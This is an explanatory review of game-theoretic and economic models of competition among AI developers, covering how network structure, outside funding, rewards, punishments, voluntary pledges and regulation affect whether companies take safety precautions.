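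Human players do seem to copy loosely. To fit people's choices in their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han needed a β of 0.01 and frequent random changes of strategy, whereas the network simulations use a β of 1. The two values aren't strictly comparable because the payoffs differ, but both games have payoffs in the tens of points. A rough estimate of the effect comes from applying Cardillo and Masuda's equation to the early race at a risk of 0.5, with payoffs averaged over competitors and 10% of developers committed. Practically none of the other developers are safe when β is 1, compared with about 28% when it is 0.01. Committed developers might therefore do some good even without hubs, if companies act as haphazardly as people in an experiment, but there is no tipping point and most of the field stays unsafe.

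### Eight companies are not a network of a thousand

The AI industry has grown, but it still has far fewer than 1,000 developers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only eight of the 47 offered the best performance available at some price, though three years earlier only two companies did. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, likewise attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and research labs.

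Eight companies selling similar models to much the same customers look more like a small complete graph than a scale-free network. None of them can have 60 competitors, and each probably competes with the other seven. If so, the complete-graph results apply rather than the hub results.

The outlook is worse still if all eight companies race for one prize. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the previous section's formula for larger fields puts the upper end of the dilemma zone at 0.97. Suppose seven of the companies are committed to safety and the risk of disaster is 0.5. The eighth would get an eighth of the prize by joining them, worth 12.5 points a round, but skipping precautions would get it the whole prize half the time, worth 75. It would gain more by skipping precautions at any risk below 0.92, even with the other seven committed to safety.

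The case for using a network is stronger if one looks beyond the frontier. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that some technology companies compete in many markets and others in only a few. Google, for example, sells phones, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI models. Smaller developers may also watch OpenAI closely while OpenAI hardly notices them. But the simulations can't represent this second case, because every link in them means both competing and copying. A company that many others watch would be influential without being in more races, so it would lack the extra prizes that make a simulated hub worth copying.

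The simulations also fix every link at the start, so a committed hub keeps all its links however many races it loses. In the OECD's data, though, a developer typically stays at the frontier for only a few months before others overtake it. A real company that slows down for safety might lose customers and attention, and with them its influence over other developers.

Suppliers come closest to being permanent hubs. According to the OECD, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI training chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. But developers buy from Nvidia and don't imitate it. A supplier could influence safety through its terms of sale, which would work more like a common rule than a good example.

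Later research hasn't tested the network result much. Pham and colleagues extended the race game from two companies to more, but put them all in one market. Two recent models of AI regulation, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) and *Trust or Check?* (2026), use populations in which anyone can meet anyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys earlier models of competing firms, but none with networks. One of those models, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, suggests that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Cimpeanu and colleagues' advice to increase diversity in the network therefore calls for care, at least if diversity means more companies.

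The most closely related newer network study, *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), concerns attack and defence in computer security. Placing players on a square lattice replaced a broad mixture of strategies with sharply separated regions in which one strategy dominated. A lattice evidently can affect the outcome of other games, even though it does little in the AI race.

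### Do AI companies copy each other's safety practices?

The best-documented case of a safety practice spreading among AI companies is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a company explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that by August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published detailed policies, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to take similar steps. A later edition lists twelve published policies. More than half of the companies with such policies announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts.

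Three of the most prominent developers went first and others followed, which looks like what the hub simulations predict. But imitation is only part of the explanation, because an outside organisation came up with the idea and a summit pressed companies to adopt it. Also, developers in the simulations copy others only because those others are earning more, and there is no sign that the followers here acted for that reason.

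The copying is also fairly shallow. The companies' policies are similar in outline, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they differ on how to define levels of risk, how often to test, and how far to go when a model proves dangerous. Some companies would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while others would only pause development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a way to measure how much companies could still learn from each other. It adds up the highest score any company achieved on each criterion to get a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best practice on every criterion. The typical company falls short of it. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. Some of the best scores on single criteria came from outside the five leading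 developers, so a company that watched only the leaders would miss those practices. The study also considers whether companies differ because those with less capable models face less pressure to publish details.

A simulated developer that copies a safe neighbour takes on all of its precautions at once, but a real company can write a safety policy far more easily than it can follow one. The 2025 report cites research showing that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best at marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst at protecting model weights from theft. Other companies may copy a cautious company's written policies long before they accept the delays involved in following them.

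## Does funding or speeding up the committed few add anything?

Funding or speeding up the committed developers added very little in the simulation where Cimpeanu and colleagues tried both. They report the result in one paragraph and don't explain it. Judging by their payoffs, a possible reason is that the money makes a committed developer worth copying, but a developer that copies it gets none of the money and soon finds that its unsafe neighbours earn more.

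### One or two developers in a thousand

The simulation used the clustered scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in an early race of 100 rounds. The researchers picked a tenth of the high-degree developers at random and made them permanently safe. They then ran the race with either no further help, 200 extra points for each committed developer (acceleration), or 10,000,000 extra points for each (funding).

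A tenth of the high-degree developers is only one developer, or perhaps two, because only about a dozen of the 1,000 developers meet the paper's definition of a hub. The phrase could also mean the best-connected tenth of the whole population, or 100 developers. But committing those 100 in the main experiment raised safety sharply without any money, so it would be odd if they had achieved so little with funding. The smaller number also fits the journal version, where Cimpeanu and colleagues write that too small a share of committed developers can't reproduce the main result, even with funding or acceleration.

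The reported outcome was "very slight improvement throughout". Funding was effective when the risk of disaster was low, and acceleration was more effective when the risk was high, though the source paragraph gives no figures for low or high risk. Neither kind of help eliminated the dilemma.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper's main results are averages over many runs, but the figure for funding and acceleration shows "typical runs". A single run depends a good deal on luck, especially if only one or two hubs are picked at random, since the hub that gets help may have 60 links in one run and 20 in the next. A difference that small between runs with and without help could easily be chance, and so could the difference between funding and acceleration. A large effect would probably have been visible even in single runs, so the finding that help did little is more trustworthy than the ranking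 of the two kinds of help.

### Why the help stops at the hub

The calculations below use the paper's payoffs but don't appear in it. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 0.5 chance of exposure, a safe developer earns 51 points a round against a safe competitor and 1.8 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 151.2(1 − p_r) against a safe competitor and 76.5(1 − p_r) against an unsafe one.

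Take a committed safe hub with 30 links, all to unsafe developers. It earns 30 × 1.8 = 54 points. If the acceleration bonus goes onto its total once, it has 254. Now take one of its neighbours with four links, whose other three neighbours are unsafe. This neighbour earns 151.2 + 3 × 76.5, or about 381, times (1 − p_r). It will tend to copy the accelerated hub if

$$254 > 381(1-p_r), \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 0.33$$

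Without the bonus, the neighbour copies the hub only if the risk is above 0.86. It always copies a funded hub. The same sum for neighbours of other sizes gives:

| Links of the unsafe neighbour | Copies the unaided hub above | Copies the accelerated hub above | Copies the funded hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | any risk | at any risk |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.33 | at any risk |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.70 | at any risk |
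| 30 | 0.98 | 0.89 | at any risk |

About half of all developers in these networks have only two links, and 200 points are enough to attract them even if there is no risk, so the other 9,999,800 points that a funded hub receives make no difference to them. Funding does more than acceleration only for better-connected neighbours, and mostly when the risk is low. This fits the researchers' report that funding works at low risk.

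A neighbour that copies the hub doesn't get the hub's bonus. With four links, it earns 51 points from its race with the hub and 1.8 from each of its other three races, about 56 in all. When it next compares itself with an unsafe neighbour, that neighbour will usually be earning more. Even an unsafe neighbour with only two links earns more than the copier at any risk below 0.75. The copier therefore goes back to skipping precautions until it compares itself with the hub again.

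A developer with four links looks at the hub a quarter of the time and at its other neighbours otherwise, so it is safe about a quarter of the time. A developer with two links is safe about half the time. In a population that is otherwise unsafe, a hub with 30 links that receives ten million points of funding therefore has at most about 15 safe neighbours at any moment, or 1.5% of the population.

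At other times the hub doesn't need the help. Each neighbour that turns safe adds about 49 points to the hub's score, so the acceleration bonus adds about as much as four safe neighbours. With seven safe neighbours out of 30, an unaided hub scores more than the four-link neighbour in the example, whatever the risk. The simulations start with half the developers safe, which gives a hub of this size about 15 safe neighbours and 792 points without help. Help makes a difference mainly when the hub's neighbours have already turned unsafe, and in that case the neighbours it converts don't stay safe.

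In a clustered network, some converts do better than this, because the hub's neighbours are often linked to each other and converts earn 51 points from each race against another convert. Suppose the convert with four links has an unsafe neighbour that also has four links and no other safe competitor. If the hub is the convert's only safe neighbour, the convert resists the unsafe one at risks above 0.85. With one more safe neighbour the boundary falls to 0.72, and with two more it falls to 0.59. A helped hub might therefore start a cluster that survives in the upper part of the dilemma zone, but at a risk of 0.5 it probably won't.

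### The same money among eight companies

If an outsider accelerates one of eight companies that all compete with each other, and the other seven are unsafe, the accelerated company earns about 213 points and each of the others earns 610(1 − p_r), where p_r is the risk. The others start to copy the accelerated company only if p_r is above 0.65.

Other companies will copy a funded safe company at any level of risk, but they don't stay safe. Suppose the risk is 0.5 and one of the seven other companies has copied the funded one. Each of the six unsafe companies has a one-in-seven chance of looking at the funded company and becoming safe. The company that switched has a six-in-seven chance of looking at an unsafe company, all of which earn more than it does, and switching back. The next change is therefore as likely to be a company becoming unsafe as one becoming safe. With two switched companies,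 a change back to unsafe is twice as likely as a change to safe, and with three it is three times as likely. Most of the time, two or fewer of the seven would be safe. All seven could become safe by chance, and they would then stay safe because there would be no unsafe company left to copy, but on average that takes more than 4,000 changes of behaviour.

These results would be weaker if copying depended less on points. Suppose β were 0.01, as in the model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to people's choices, instead of 1. At a risk of 0.5, the neighbour with four links would then copy an unaided hub 20% of the times it looked at the hub, an accelerated one 65% of the time, and a funded one always. The convert would go back to being unsafe 79% of the times it looked at an unsafe neighbour like its former self, instead of practically every time. Acceleration would then achieve a good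 part of what funding does, for a tiny fraction of the points.

### Paying everyone who is careful

If converts relapse because they aren't paid, the obvious remedy is to pay them too. In the simulation, this would have cost no more than paying one or two hubs. The ten million points given to the hubs could instead have paid each of the 1,000 developers 10,000 points a round for as long as it was safe. An unsafe developer with 60 links could earn at most about 9,070, even with every neighbour safe and no risk of disaster. Being safe would always pay better, so nobody would have a reason to go back.

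Three of the same researchers, Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), studied payments of this kind in a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* simulates an outside investor that pays cooperators on the same two kinds of scale-free network. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a defector facing a cooperator earns 1.8, and every other payoff is 0. None of the players is committed. The investor checks the population in every generation and pays only players cooperating at that moment, so players can start receiving the payment if they switch to cooperating and lose it if they defect.

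Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, extended the work. They compared three rules for choosing whom to pay:

- Pay every cooperator whenever the share of cooperators in the whole population falls to a set level.
- Pay a cooperator when few enough of its own neighbours cooperate.
- Pay only cooperators with enough links.

The last rule is the closest to funding hubs, and it did poorly on cost. Hubs earn so much from their many games that only enormous payments affect the outcome. The researchers conclude that leaving out poorly connected players makes the investment "unprofitable and even futile" on both kinds of network. Paying only one or two hubs is an extreme case of leaving out such players, so this finding agrees with the disappointing result in the AI race.

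Paying more widely can backfire, however. When the investor paid many cooperators too little, defection could end up higher than if it had paid nobody. The payments let isolated cooperators survive in neighbourhoods full of defectors. The defectors exploited them, multiplied, and then took over larger groups of cooperators that would otherwise have survived. In some runs, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed while the investor kept paying. By contrast, Cimpeanu and colleagues note that on a lattice or a complete graph, a larger payment never leaves fewer cooperators than a smaller one.

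How far this happens depends on clustering and on how players copy. When every player simply copied its most successful neighbour, payments backfired mostly on networks with low clustering. On clustered networks, a very small payment at the right moment was often enough to make the population fully cooperative quickly. Without it, cooperation tended to collapse if the oldest and best-connected players started out as defectors. Paying while more than half the players were already cooperating mostly wasted money. But when players copied with some randomness, as developers do in the AI race, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that underpayment did harm on clustered networks too, although clustering still made success at least ten times cheaper.

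Watching each neighbourhood and paying cooperators in danger of switching was the cheapest way to reach very high cooperation. It was also the rule most likely to do harm if the investor set the payment or the threshold wrongly. When players copied their most successful neighbour, excluding only the least connected players from the scheme lowered its cost and removed this risk. These results are better supported than the one on funding and acceleration because each is an average over 30 runs per setting, on ten networks of each kind.

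A funder of cautious AI companies can't copy these rules directly. The prisoner's dilemma in these studies has no risk of disaster, and the investor can see who is cooperating without spending anything. Cimpeanu and colleagues also point out that real players might notice the investor and change their behaviour to qualify for funding. A funder would welcome that if the precautions were real, but a company might also learn which precautions the funder can see and take only those.

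### Why would acceleration do better at high risk?

One reading of the report that acceleration has its merits at high risk is that it does better there than at low risk. We would expect this from the payoffs, because as the risk rises, more neighbours find the accelerated hub worth copying and more of the converts stay safe.

It may also mean that acceleration does better than funding at high risk, which would be much harder to explain. A neighbour that would copy a hub with 200 extra points would also copy one with ten million, and the committed hub never changes, whatever it earns. So at each step, funding converts at least as many of the hub's neighbours as acceleration does.

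This result comes from single runs with one or two recipients, so chance is a more likely explanation than the kind of exploitation that the 2023 study found, and a funder shouldn't use it to choose between money and speed. Exploitation is still possible. An unsafe developer earns about twice as much against a safe competitor as against an unsafe one, so each developer that becomes safe raises the earnings of its unsafe neighbours, and others may then copy those neighbours. At moderate risks, funding also converts developers with ten or more links, which acceleration doesn't, and each of these benefits several unsafe neighbours before it becomes unsafe again. Nobody has shown that this happens in the AI race, though.

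### A bonus is not a head start

A safe developer that actually moved at double speed would outrun unsafe competitors, which move at 1.5 times normal speed. A hub with 30 links would then win all 30 of its races and earn 200 points a round from each, or 6,000 a round in total. The simulated hub gets the 200 points only once and still loses every race against an unsafe neighbour.

The neighbours' earnings would change too. The neighbour with four links would no longer win the prize in its race with the hub, so its earnings would drop from 381(1 − p_r) to about 230(1 − p_r). In the simulation, it still collects that prize while the hub collects a bonus for the same race. The experiment therefore tests whether developers imitate a competitor that an outsider has made richer, but not what happens when a cautious developer takes the prize from them, which is the main reason to want cautious developers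 to be fast.

The paper doesn't explicitly say that the bonus applies once rather than once per race. If it applied to every race, an accelerated hub with 30 links would have over 6,000 points, more than nearly any neighbour could earn, and acceleration would be almost the same as funding. The paper reports a difference between the two, which makes a one-time bonus more likely, but single runs can't confirm this.

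### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Later work by the same group doesn't appear to have repeated it. Repeating it would require the original program, which Cimpeanu and colleagues offer on request, because the written description is unclear about how many recipients there are and what form the bonus takes.

Neither of the group's 2026 race experiments, one with people and one by Pham and colleagues with language models, includes an outsider who pays or speeds up a player. Players in both can respond to what their competitors have just done, which developers in the network simulations can't do. Fernández Domingos and Han name the 2022 network study among the models that leave out strategies that start unsafe and then copy the competitor. If real developers behave like that, a committed hub might influence its competitors by acting safely where they can see it, without having to earn more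 than they do.

They suggest further experiments on transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown, but not on funding or acceleration. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, it is still an open question which institutional arrangements best align companies' competitive goals with safety.

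## Is it better to reward the cautious or to punish the unsafe?

When competitors police each other, punishing unsafe developers usually makes a race safer than rewarding cautious ones does. But punishment can also stop developers from taking risks that would have paid off for all of them. Rewards between competitors don't have this drawback, mainly because they don't last. An outside body can sustain rewards, but they can then discourage useful risks too.

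Most of this section draws on the 2021 race model by Han and colleagues. In that model, developers give up some of their own speed to reward or punish other developers in the race. The model has no outside funder, so its results need some adapting before a government or foundation can use them.

### Competitors that help or hinder each other

The model adds two kinds of developer to the early race described above. Both always take precautions, and both respond to what their competitor did in the previous round. A punisher slows an unsafe competitor by an amount s_β and loses s_α of its own speed in doing so. A rewarder speeds up a safe competitor by s_β, again at a cost of s_α to itself. A plain safe developer takes precautions but neither rewards nor punishes anybody. From the second round on, the speeds are:

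| Pairing | Speed of the first | Speed of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher and unsafe developer | 1 − s_α | s − s_β |
| Rewarder and plain safe developer | 1 − s_α | 1 + s_β |
| Two rewarders | 1 + s_β − s_α | 1 + s_β − s_α |
| Rewarder and unsafe developer | 1 | s |

In practice, a company might punish a competitor by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or reward it by sharing knowledge or staff. The effect on speed is fixed and doesn't build up over the rounds. A strong enough punishment can cut a developer's speed to zero, so that it stops, or below zero, so that it loses work it has already done. Han and colleagues point out that a company might also sabotage a competitor just to get ahead, but in their model only safe developers punish, and they punish only unsafe ones.

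### How strong must punishment be?

Suppose that punishing costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from its target, so s_α = s_β. The unsafe developer is still the faster of the two and still wins, but it takes longer. After one round at full speed it moves at s − s_α, so the race lasts

$$r = 1+\frac{W-s}{s-s_\alpha} = \frac{W-s_\alpha}{s-s_\alpha}$$

rounds. The unsafe developer then gets B/r a round, if no disaster strikes, and the punisher gets none of the prize. Two punishers have nobody to punish, so they get B/2W each, like any other pair of safe developers. Leaving out the small income from sales, punishers earn more than unsafe developers in a population with half of each when

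$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\frac{B}{r}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}$$

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a race of 100 rounds, this gives:

| Speed that each side loses | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Imitation favours punishers above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | never | 0.33 |

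In the last row, punishment covers the whole dilemma zone, but only because neither side ever finishes. Punishers still earn higher payoffs on average because they do well when they meet each other. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cooperation games, where punishment helps only if it reduces the punisher's payoff much less than the target's.

The rows in between depend on counting earnings per round. If there is only one prize and it will still be there later, an unsafe developer that needs 198 rounds instead of 67 collects the same 10,000 points. Counted per race, the boundary stays at 0.67 however much the punisher slows its target, until both come to a halt. Mere delay is then no deterrent. (It might still be useful to the rest of the world, which would have more time to prepare, but the model doesn't count that.)

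Punishment works far better when it slows the punisher only a little. If a punisher can slow an unsafe developer by at least half a unit more than it slows itself, the punisher becomes the faster of the two and takes the prize.

### What happened at each level of risk

Han and colleagues calculated what fraction of the time a population of 100 developers would be unsafe for many combinations of s_α and s_β, with a speed advantage of 1.5.

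| Risk of disaster | With punishers | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | No unsafe development | No unsafe development |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Much less unsafe development, especially if punishing is cheap and strong | Usually less effective than punishment |
| Below 0.33 | Less unsafe development if punishing is cheap and strong, although developers would earn more by skipping precautions | Still mostly unsafe |

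Inside the dilemma zone, rewards did better than punishment only when they slowed the rewarder a lot and sped up its competitor even more. In one such case, at a risk of 0.75, the rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed and its competitor gains 3. A plain safe developer that meets a rewarder then moves at four times normal speed, while the rewarder goes backwards. It is hard to think of a real arrangement between companies that resembles this.

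The general pattern held when developers copied success more closely, and when someone might expose unsafe developers and cost them a round's income.

### Why punishment can go too far

At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 points a round each and two safe ones earn 50. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.1 of its speed to reduce an unsafe competitor's speed by 1. The punisher now moves at 0.9 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins in about 111 rounds and earns 90 points a round, while the unsafe developer gets nothing. Imitation therefore favours punishers, and once everyone is a punisher, anyone who skips precautions loses. The developers are then stuck at 50 points a round each, although they would have earned 67.5 if they had all skipped precautions.

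Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The punisher's advantage comes from the speeds, so it exists whether the risk is high or low.

Over-regulation in this sense is judged only by what developers earn, and it can happen only if the race for the prize can be repeated. If powerful AI is a one-time prize, punishment has no useful risk-taking to suppress, and the main argument for preferring rewards no longer applies.

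Punishers don't stay dominant forever. Once punishment has made every developer safe, those who don't punish earn as much as those who do, so non-punishers can spread by chance. When there are enough of them, unsafe developers can return and exploit them, until punishers drive the unsafe developers out again.

### Why rewards fade

Suppose a rewarder gives up half a unit of speed and its partner gains a whole one. Two rewarders then both move at 1.5, as fast as unsafe developers, but without the risk. They earn 75 points a round each, which is more than two unsafe developers earn at any risk above zero. In a half-and-half population, imitation favours rewarders over unsafe developers when

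$$p_r > 1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}$$

which in this example means a risk above 0.67 rather than 0.78. If the partner gains no more speed than the rewarder loses, rewards achieve nothing.

But a plain safe developer does even better against a rewarder. It accepts the help and gives none, so it moves at a speed of 2 while the rewarder moves at 0.5. It wins the prize in about 50 rounds, and the rewarder gets nothing. Plain safe developers therefore always displace rewarders, and in the dilemma zone unsafe developers then displace plain safe ones. Rewarders were rare in all the calculations, but they did some good by helping safe behaviour return to an unsafe population.

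For the same reason, rewards don't over-regulate. When the risk is low, generous rewarders might displace unsafe developers for a while, but safe developers who give no rewards would soon replace the rewarders, and unsafe developers would return. When Han and colleagues put punishers and rewarders in the same population, punishers also accepted rewards without giving any, and the results were similar to those with punishment alone.

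Based on these results, they advise rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, because rewards do less damage than sanctions if the risk turns out to be small. They favour sanctions when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This is sensible advice for competitors, but it doesn't carry over directly to outsiders.

### What changes when an outsider pays

Rewards fade among competitors because developers that help others lose speed, and safe developers that don't help can exploit this. An outside body avoids the problem because it isn't in the race, so helping doesn't slow it down, and it can help every safe developer.

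The same payoffs can be used to calculate how much speed the outsider would have to provide. If it raises every safe developer's speed from 1 to 1.4, while unsafe developers stay at 1.5, safe developers still lose every race against unsafe ones, and imitation favours safety only above a risk of 0.69. If it raises their speed to 1.6, they win all of those races and imitation favours safety at any risk. Most of the benefit comes when safe developers become faster than unsafe ones. An agency that slowed unsafe developers would face a similar threshold. If it slowed them to 1.1, imitation would favour safety only above a risk of 0.70, but if it slowed them to 0.9, they would no longer win.

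Lasting rewards can also cause the over-regulation that rewards between competitors avoid. At a risk of 0.1, a bonus of just over 85 points a round would make caution the better choice for every developer, whatever the others did. Not counting the bonus, each would then earn 50 points instead of 67.5. Competitors can't keep this up, but a rich and determined foundation could. So the finding that rewards are harmless at low risk doesn't apply to outside funders, at least if harm is measured by developers' earnings.

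Once everyone is cautious, a funder that rewards caution has to pay everyone, whereas an agency that relies on sanctions has nobody to punish and pays only for inspections. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (a 2014 study of incentive budgets) cites earlier models in which institutions needed less money to sustain cooperation by punishing than by rewarding. But a foundation can't punish developers, so it has to make its rewards as cheap as it can.

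### Whom to pay

Several studies have looked for the cheapest way for an outside investor to produce cooperation. They all model a simple prisoner's dilemma rather than an AI race, so they leave out development speeds, a final prize and the risk of disaster.

In *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies*, Han, Lynch and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice. Each player has four neighbours and copies whichever of them scored highest. The payoffs are the same as in the previous section's cooperation game, with 1 point for mutual cooperation and 1.8 for exploiting a cooperator.

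A lone defector among cooperators scores 4 × 1.8 = 7.2. Each cooperator next to it scores 3, and the cooperators behind them score 4. If the investor pays every cooperator less than 3.2, the cooperators next to the defector copy it. If the payment is between 3.2 and 4.2, nobody switches. Above 4.2, the defector's neighbours outscore it, so it becomes a cooperator.

Paying every cooperator is wasteful, because most cooperators in a large cluster are in no danger of switching. The investor can instead pay only those with at least one defecting neighbour. Each payment has to be larger, at least 5.2 points, but far fewer players receive one, so the total cost of reaching full cooperation is much lower. If the investor pays only cooperators with two or more defecting neighbours, cooperation settles at a partial level, and the investor has to keep paying every generation to maintain it.

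Stopping the payments too early was also a mistake. When the investor paid all cooperators until, say, half the population cooperated, cooperation fell again as soon as the payments stopped, and the cycle repeated. The investor avoided this by paying until nearly everyone cooperated.

On the scale-free networks that Cimpeanu and colleagues studied in 2019 and 2023, the same rules gave less dependable results.

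| Whom the investor pays | On a lattice | On scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperators, whenever cooperation is below a set level | Full cooperation if the level is close to 100%, otherwise cycles | Cheap on clustered networks if players copy their best neighbour; otherwise the investor must pay nearly everyone |
| Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours | Full cooperation at a much lower cost | Cheapest way to reach very high cooperation, but the most likely to backfire |
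| Only well-connected cooperators | Doesn't apply, since all have four neighbours | Usually expensive for what it achieves |
| Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours, except the least connected 5% of players | Not tested | Cheaper than the second rule and without its danger, if players copy their best neighbour |

In networks without clustering, the investor often needed payments many times larger than on a lattice. Cooperation in these networks was already high without any help, and the remaining defectors were near poorly connected players, whom payments to hubs never reached.

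Some evidence does favor rewarding hubs. In the 2019 study, Cimpeanu and colleagues report that small payments to players with at least 60% as many links as the largest hub could cheaply bring a clustered network to full cooperation. They don't repeat this claim in 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with their finding that only enormous payments to hubs have much effect. The 2014 study on incentive budgets, which used a game where players contribute to a common pool, found that hubs should get larger rewards if contributions are very productive. Hubs may therefore deserve a larger share in some games, but this evidence doesn't justify giving them all the rewards.

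The results also depend on how players copy one another. In 2019, Cimpeanu and colleagues expected that some randomness in whom players copy would make harmful payments rarer, but their 2023 study found the opposite on clustered networks. *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (a 2021 study of a bargaining game) found that the best rule can be quite different when players often experiment with new behaviour, as people do in the laboratory. A funder that based its rule on a simulation with strict copying could therefore choose the wrong recipients.

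Much of this comparison doesn't apply to leading AI companies. If eight companies all compete with each other, they all have the same neighbours, so paying safe developers with unsafe competitors means paying every safe developer until the last unsafe one reforms. The funder still has to decide when to stop. Han reports that when everyone interacts with everyone, stopping at a threshold is often cheaper than paying unconditionally, but that the results depend heavily on how closely players copy success. In the early race, if each pair of companies ran its own race, the funder could stop once six of the eight companies were safe at a risk of 0.75, but could never stop at a risk of 0.5.

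A rule based on neighbours also needs the most information, which a real funder would have to pay for. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, a 2025 study of the same kind of investor, finds that the cheapest way to increase cooperation doesn't necessarily leave the population best off.

### Sanctions for those who sign

An investor that pays too widely wastes money, and an agency that punishes too widely may suppress useful risks. In 2022, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira proposed a way to avoid the second problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers can agree to be safe, and only a developer that signs the agreement and then breaks it is punished. According to Han's summary, this greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone but did not reduce it at low risks, where punishing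 every unsafe developer had reduced it too much.

The payoffs of the early race suggest why a pledge can do this. Suppose a signer takes precautions when racing other signers and skips them when racing anyone who refuses to sign. At a risk of 0.5, two signers each earn 50 points a round, while developers in any other pair each earn 37.5, so signing is the better choice. At a risk of 0.1, two signers would still each earn 50, but developers in other pairs would each earn 67.5, so nobody has a reason to sign. With the usual speed advantage of 1.5, signing becomes the better choice above a risk of a third, which is also where safety becomes better for the developers as a group, so the dilemma zone disappears.

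The conditionally safe strategy described earlier failed because a developer using it found out about its competitor one round too late. A reliable pledge provides that information before the race begins. At a risk of 0.5, a developer that signs and then secretly skips precautions earns 75 points a round instead of 50, so deterring it requires an expected sanction of more than 25 points a round. In related work on cooperation games, Han and others found that commitments work only if the penalty is high enough to deter fake signers and the burden of arranging the agreement is small compared with the benefit of cooperation.

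Han concludes that governments should make it easy for companies to enter such agreements. An outside funder could also help by paying for the inspections or holding deposits that companies forfeit if they break the agreement. That could cost much less than bonuses large enough to compete with the prize. However, the calculation above assumes that signers can safely wait to see who signs and really would skip precautions against a competitor that refuses. If the risk extended to the public, carrying out this threat would be dangerous. With eight companies in one race, a single refusal could also free the other seven to skip precautions.

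### A rule that lowers safety

Sanctions can fail in the opposite way, by requiring too little safety. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) model two companies that build a product in two stages. The first company develops a general AI model, and the second adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. Each can spend money on performance and on safety, and they share the revenue, which rises as either improves. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either stage.

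In their basic example, two companies split revenue equally, and each further bit of safety costs more than the last. Without regulation, the first company brings safety to 0.25 and the second adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. A regulator then sets a minimum of 0.4 for the finished product, below its existing level, and holds only the second company to it. The first company can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the second to reach 0.4. It would lose 0.05 in revenue but save 0.0625 in costs, so it does this. The second company does no more than the rule requires, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

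In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below that range, the first company would lose more revenue than it saved. Above 0.5, the rule requires more than the companies would have done anyway, so safety rises.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of the model with costs of this shape has some weak rule that backfires, as long as the companies would spend something on both safety and performance without regulation. Weak rules could still backfire when the companies were allowed to renegotiate how they share revenue, but only within a narrow range, and the loss of safety was modest. A rule that applied only to the first company never backfired.

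Stricter rules for both companies could make the product safer and both companies more profitable. In the basic example, if the first company must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the second must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company earns more. Each wanted the other to invest more from the start, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so. Regulation makes that promise credible, much as a sanction does for companies that sign a pledge.

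These companies are supplier and customer, not competitors in a race. Laufer and colleagues present their results as possibilities rather than predictions, and suggest that competition between developers of general models could weaken the effect, because customers might choose a supplier that had already done more of the safety work. Still, a foundation that pays the companies adapting an AI model to test it thoroughly could run into the same problem, because the model's developer would have less reason to test it first.

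## Does extra money make a developer safer or only faster?

In economic models of the AI race, extra money makes developers faster, but it makes them safer only under some conditions. If every firm gets more money to spend as it likes, the risk of disaster falls when there are few firms and rises when there are many. Money reserved for safety work lowers the risk, although developers respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

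Unlike the committed developers in the simulations, those in the models below choose how to use what they get.

### More money for every firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. Putting more into safety delays the firm's AGI but lowers the probability of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm.

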